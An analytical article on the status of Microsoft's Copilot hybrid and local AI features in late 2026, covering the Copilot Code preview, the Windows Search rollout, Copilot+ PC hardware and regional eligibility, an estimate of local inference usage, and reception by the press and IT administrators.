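In November, Microsoft was still at the demonstration stage with the general assistant. At Ignite it showed Copilot sorting PDFs, and in a video it showed Copilot troubleshooting a PC. It presented both as upcoming features. *What is New in Microsoft Copilot for October 2026* (2026), Microsoft's monthly list for Microsoft 365 customers, has 14 headings, ranging from accounting skills in Excel to a legal plugin for Word. None mentions local models or hybrid intelligence.

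Copilot Code is the closest thing to a release. Giret (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Copilot Code in Windows Copilot App is Now Available for Insiders*, that Microsoft had opened a preview to Windows Insiders in the US and Canada who subscribe to Microsoft 365 Premium or Pro. Copilot Code is separate from GitHub Copilot and is aimed at people who don't program. According to Endicott (2026), in *Want an app that doesn’t exist?*, it builds working apps from requests in everyday language and files on the PC. For example, someone with a spreadsheet of household bills might ask for an app that tracks them.

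There is no evidence that Copilot Code uses local models. It can work with local files, but a cloud model can do that too once the app uploads their contents. The eligibility rules cover country, subscription and Insider membership, but don't mention a Copilot+ PC. If that list is complete, Copilot Code has to work on PCs that have no suitable local model, which suggests that it uses cloud models.

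Code's timetable also suggests how to read Microsoft's other dates. On 29 September, *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reported that Code would enter Frontier, Microsoft's early-access program, at the end of that month and become broadly available "in the coming weeks". More than nine weeks later, people outside that program were getting a preview in two countries. By that standard, "coming months" could easily extend well into 2027. Microsoft may also hold features back for good reasons, as it did with Recall, which it released ten months late after rebuilding its security.

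### Windows Search

Millward reports that on the day of the event, Microsoft began rolling out the new Windows Search to Insiders in the experimental channel, where volunteers get the earliest versions. Microsoft promised lower memory use as well as faster search and a single list of results. It planned to fine-tune how the search handles typing errors and synonyms over the following weeks.

The link with Copilot is a separate step, and people will have to opt in. Microsoft's October post also promised ways to take action from the taskbar search box. Quickenden saw this as expanding the purpose of Search from finding things to also getting things done. Microsoft did not name the first markets or the PCs that will qualify.

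An earlier upgrade reached users unevenly. Microsoft's *Previewing improved Windows Search on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2025) introduced search by meaning, but only on Copilot+ PCs with Snapdragon chips, so owners of machines with AMD and Intel chips had to wait. The search supported six languages (Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish) and at first covered only files saved on the PC in folders that Windows had indexed. If Microsoft stages the Copilot link the same way, two people with similar laptops could get it months apart because they have different chips or use different languages.

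### Who is left out

Microsoft has promised Copilot's hybrid features only for Copilot+ PCs. That excludes most older computers and can exclude powerful ones, because a desktop with a fast graphics card and plenty of memory may lack the NPU that the standard requires. Such a desktop can still run GitHub Copilot's local model, as El Bruno's did with four graphics cards.

By contrast, a basic Copilot+ laptop meets the standard for Copilot's features but lacks the memory for the local coding model. The "Copilot+ PC" label is therefore a poor guide for buyers, since it covers both this laptop and an RTX Spark machine with eight times the memory. Only the 128 GB versions of the RTX Spark machine look like a safe choice for someone who wants both the Copilot features and the coding model.

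A basic Copilot+ PC may also get weaker hybrid features in Copilot, because it may not receive Aion 1.0 Plan, Microsoft's small model for running agents. Without that model, Copilot could still organize files or diagnose a fault, but it would have to send more of the work and more of the user's text to the cloud. The same feature could therefore have quite different privacy consequences depending on the PC.

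Access also depends on the user's country. Microsoft announced the Dev Box for US customers only, and an Insider in Germany or Japan can't join the Copilot Code preview even with the right subscription. Microsoft hasn't named any countries for Copilot's hybrid features. Recall was delayed in the European Economic Area, and the hybrid features could be too.

People who connect their own model to the GitHub Copilot app need no paid plan, though GitHub labels this option a public preview. Copilot Code, also a preview, requires a paid Microsoft 365 plan. In September, Microsoft said that from 2 November it would turn on usage-based billing by default for eligible services in Microsoft 365 Copilot Business, which is for small and midsize companies.

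### How much local AI people already use

Davuluri's figure for Copilot+ PCs, tens of millions of business laptops a year, describes production. Some of those laptops will replace older Copilot+ PCs and others will sit in warehouses for a while, so this figure alone isn't enough to work out how many are in use.

The other figure, more than 2 trillion local inferences a month, would average about 40,000 per PC if spread over 50 million PCs. A camera effect that runs a small model on every frame of a video call, at 30 frames a second, makes 108,000 inferences an hour, so about 22 minutes of video calls a month on each PC would account for the entire total. Microsoft hasn't said how it counts inferences, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the figure is compatible with almost no use of local language models, let alone agents.

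### Reception

Few people can use the hybrid features, so reactions have mostly been to the plan. Press coverage was fairly favorable. Bowden expected the features to "breathe new life" into Copilot+ PCs. Hediger's *Windows für hybride Intelligenz* presented the announcement to Swiss readers as a vision for Windows, which fairly describes what Microsoft had to show that day. Quickenden considered the hardware less important than the plan to make Copilot part of the operating system.

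That last idea is also the one most likely to annoy users, after the backlash that Foley discussed with Davuluri in September. Making the Search link opt-in looks like a response to earlier complaints, or at least a way to avoid new ones. Whether it prevents complaints will depend on how often Windows prompts people to turn the link on.

The hands-on accounts are more favorable, but they come from people who sought the feature out. The blogger mniehaus expects some AI work to move from the cloud to local machines over time. When mniehaus's free GitHub Copilot subscription expired, Microsoft wasn't accepting new paying customers because of "capacity issues", and mniehaus switched to Claude. A local model works even when Microsoft's data centers have no room for new customers, an advantage the company rarely advertises.

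Developpez.com reported that administrators were more alarmed. The central controls that might reassure them are not generally available. Some controls for GitHub Copilot did arrive on time. Since 7 October, companies have been able to require its sandbox and set limits that "developers cannot weaken", without waiting for Intune. Copilot's planned file actions have no equivalent controls yet.

In *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT*, a Microsoft post of 17 November, John Cable counts AI agents among the things IT teams now have to manage and warns that another tool only adds "one more thing". Many midsize companies leave such decisions to outside IT providers. Peter Rodenhauser, president of one such provider, Corsica Technologies, told Millward that customers rely heavily on firms like his to explain what AI tools can do and how "to not get too far out over your skis".
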